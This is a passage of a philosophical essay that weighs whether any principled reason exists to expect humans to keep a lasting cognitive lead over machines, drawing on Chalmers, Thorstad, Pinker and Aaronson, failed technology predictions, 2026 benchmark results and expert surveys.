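Evolution produced human intelligence without having any intelligence itself. Chollet could answer that evolution doesn't design anything, but engineers don't have to design every detail either. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned draughts through practice and came to play better than he did. He designed how it learned but didn't specify the moves it would make. His program shows that programmers can produce an ability they don't have, though it doesn't refute Chollet's claim about intelligence in general, because draughts is a narrow skill.

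A related objection concerns Chalmers's assumption that smarter designers will always make proportionately smarter machines. He supported it by comparing Turing, whose ideas led to the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing comparable. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that such an example shows only that the assumption holds at some points.

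Thorstad's reply weakens the case for an explosion, but people could lose their lead without one. Suppose machines reach human level, the next generation is 10 per cent better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Progress would almost stop once machines were about 21 per cent better than people.

### Smarter at what?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks comparisons of this kind make little sense. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange Aaronson published in 2022, Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real about people. Those who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the others, so a single number summarises much of the difference between them. He compares this to an overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, but nobody could build a supercar by extrapolating the rating.

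Pinker adds that if a high IQ score were enough, machines would have been superintelligent since the 1970s, when simple programs could already remember strings of digits far better than people. He thinks "superintelligence", like "superpower", names a collection of imaginary abilities that no single mechanism would supply.

Aaronson replies that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have said the same about the computer, since it would have seemed absurd to expect one device to play music, store books, send messages and do difficult sums. He also suggests a standard that doesn't depend on IQ, under which a machine would be superintelligent if it surpassed von Neumann in understanding as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. He doesn't know whether anyone will build such a machine, but he sees no reason in physics or logic why they couldn't.

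Pinker is right that people and machines do not have to differ along a single scale. A calculator is better than any person at multiplication and worse at nearly everything else. But the weaker claim does not depend on such a scale. Nobody has given a principled reason why humans should be the best at any cognitive task that people perform for centuries to come. This excludes tasks that require a human by definition, such as winning a chess tournament that admits only people.

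Put this way, the claim allows a different machine to be best at each task. If such machines existed, engineers could connect them to a program that chose the right one for each task. Choosing is also a cognitive task, so the claim already covers it. A critic who thinks combining abilities is the real difficulty would have to explain why people can do it but no machine ever could.

Pinker also doubts that anyone would have a reason to copy every human ability. He mentions the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted decades ago, which are physically possible but would be hard to build and of little use. There may likewise be no demand for machines with some human abilities. That might stop engineers from building them, but it would not show that building them is impossible.

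### Predictions that computers never would

Pinker admits that it is "notoriously foolish" to say what a technology will never do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only to play chess would ever beat everyone. Deep Blue, which only played chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Bender and Koller's 2020 prediction about simple sums failed within months.

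Optimists have a bad record as well. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Chalmers lists forecasts by I. J. Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and by Yudkowsky, who in 1996 expected the singularity by 2021 and later abandoned the estimate.

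Predictions that machines will never do something can only fail or remain open, so every settled case is a failure, and counting failures is unfair to the people who made the predictions. Their reasons are more informative. Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, and nobody expects a machine to overturn that proof. Hofstadter had only a sense that great chess needed general intelligence, and Hut had only an impression of how hard Go is. Such impressions are weak evidence, even from people who know the subject well.

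### What machines could do by October 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematical problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, but these changes could not account for most of the rise.

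Few people could solve even one of these problems, so the result is weak evidence about the abilities of average people. A better test of those is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

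Machines have done worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the models were older than GPT-6 Astra.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not yet released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company warns that the others may contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to judge how important the manuscripts are.

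These results show that machines can solve some research-level mathematical problems, but not that they will match people at everything. Test designers prefer tasks with answers that are easy to check, and computers can practise such tasks millions of times. Choosing a question worth asking, or noticing that a correct result is trivial, is harder to score and therefore harder to train machines to do. Progress on one kind of task may not carry over to the other, and fourteen months of rapid gains cannot establish what will happen over centuries.

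The remaining failures are not evidence of a lasting human lead either. People acquire research judgement through years of practice and criticism, and a critic who treats the rejected papers as evidence of a barrier would have to explain what stops machines from acquiring it too.

### Asking experts about "ever"

A few surveys of experts on when human-level machines will arrive have included "never" as an answer. At AI@50, a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth project, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Some may have chosen "never" because "every aspect" could include consciousness.

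In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked 170 researchers about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Each gave the year by which the probability of such machines would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, or answered "never". Only 1.2 per cent of the researchers answered "never" for the 10 per cent level, compared with 4.1 per cent for the 50 per cent level and 16.5 per cent for the 90 per cent level. Someone who answered "never" only for the 90 per cent level thinks the machines are possible, but that there will always be more than a 10 per cent chance that they won't arrive, perhaps because of a war or a ban.

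The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more demanding than human level. The median expert still gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it does arrive by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050. The other 20 per cent covers slow progress, disasters, bans and disagreement about the definition, as well as impossibility.

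These surveys differed in their respondents and questions, so they don't show that experts have changed their minds since 2006. A vote also can't establish whether a barrier exists. The weaker claim is about reasons, and the 50 people who chose "never" at AI@50 did not have to give one.

### Is this an argument from ignorance?

The weaker claim is only that nobody has produced a good reason to expect a lasting human lead. A critic may object that this treats the lack of a known barrier as proof that none exists. That inference would be a fallacy, but the claim does not depend on it.

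How much a failed search for a barrier counts as evidence against one depends on how likely the search was to find it if it existed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a barrier exists. If the attempts so far had a 60 per cent chance of finding an existing barrier, their failure should lower her estimate to about 29 per cent. If they had only a 10 per cent chance, her estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent.

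Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Able people have looked for a barrier since the 1950s without finding one, though many badly wanted to. But a barrier could exist and take much longer to prove. Mathematicians took about two thousand years to prove that nobody can square the circle with a compass and straightedge, and they understood circles much better than we understand the brain.

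The critic can fairly add that nobody has given a principled reason why machines must overtake people. The weaker claim is therefore no basis for a forecast. Chalmers thinks those who predict an intelligence explosion have to argue that nothing will prevent it, and those who deny it have to say what will. Anyone who confidently expects people to stay ahead for centuries is also making a forecast and has to support it. Pointing out that machines have not yet caught up isn't enough, because that would be just as true if they were going to catch up next year.
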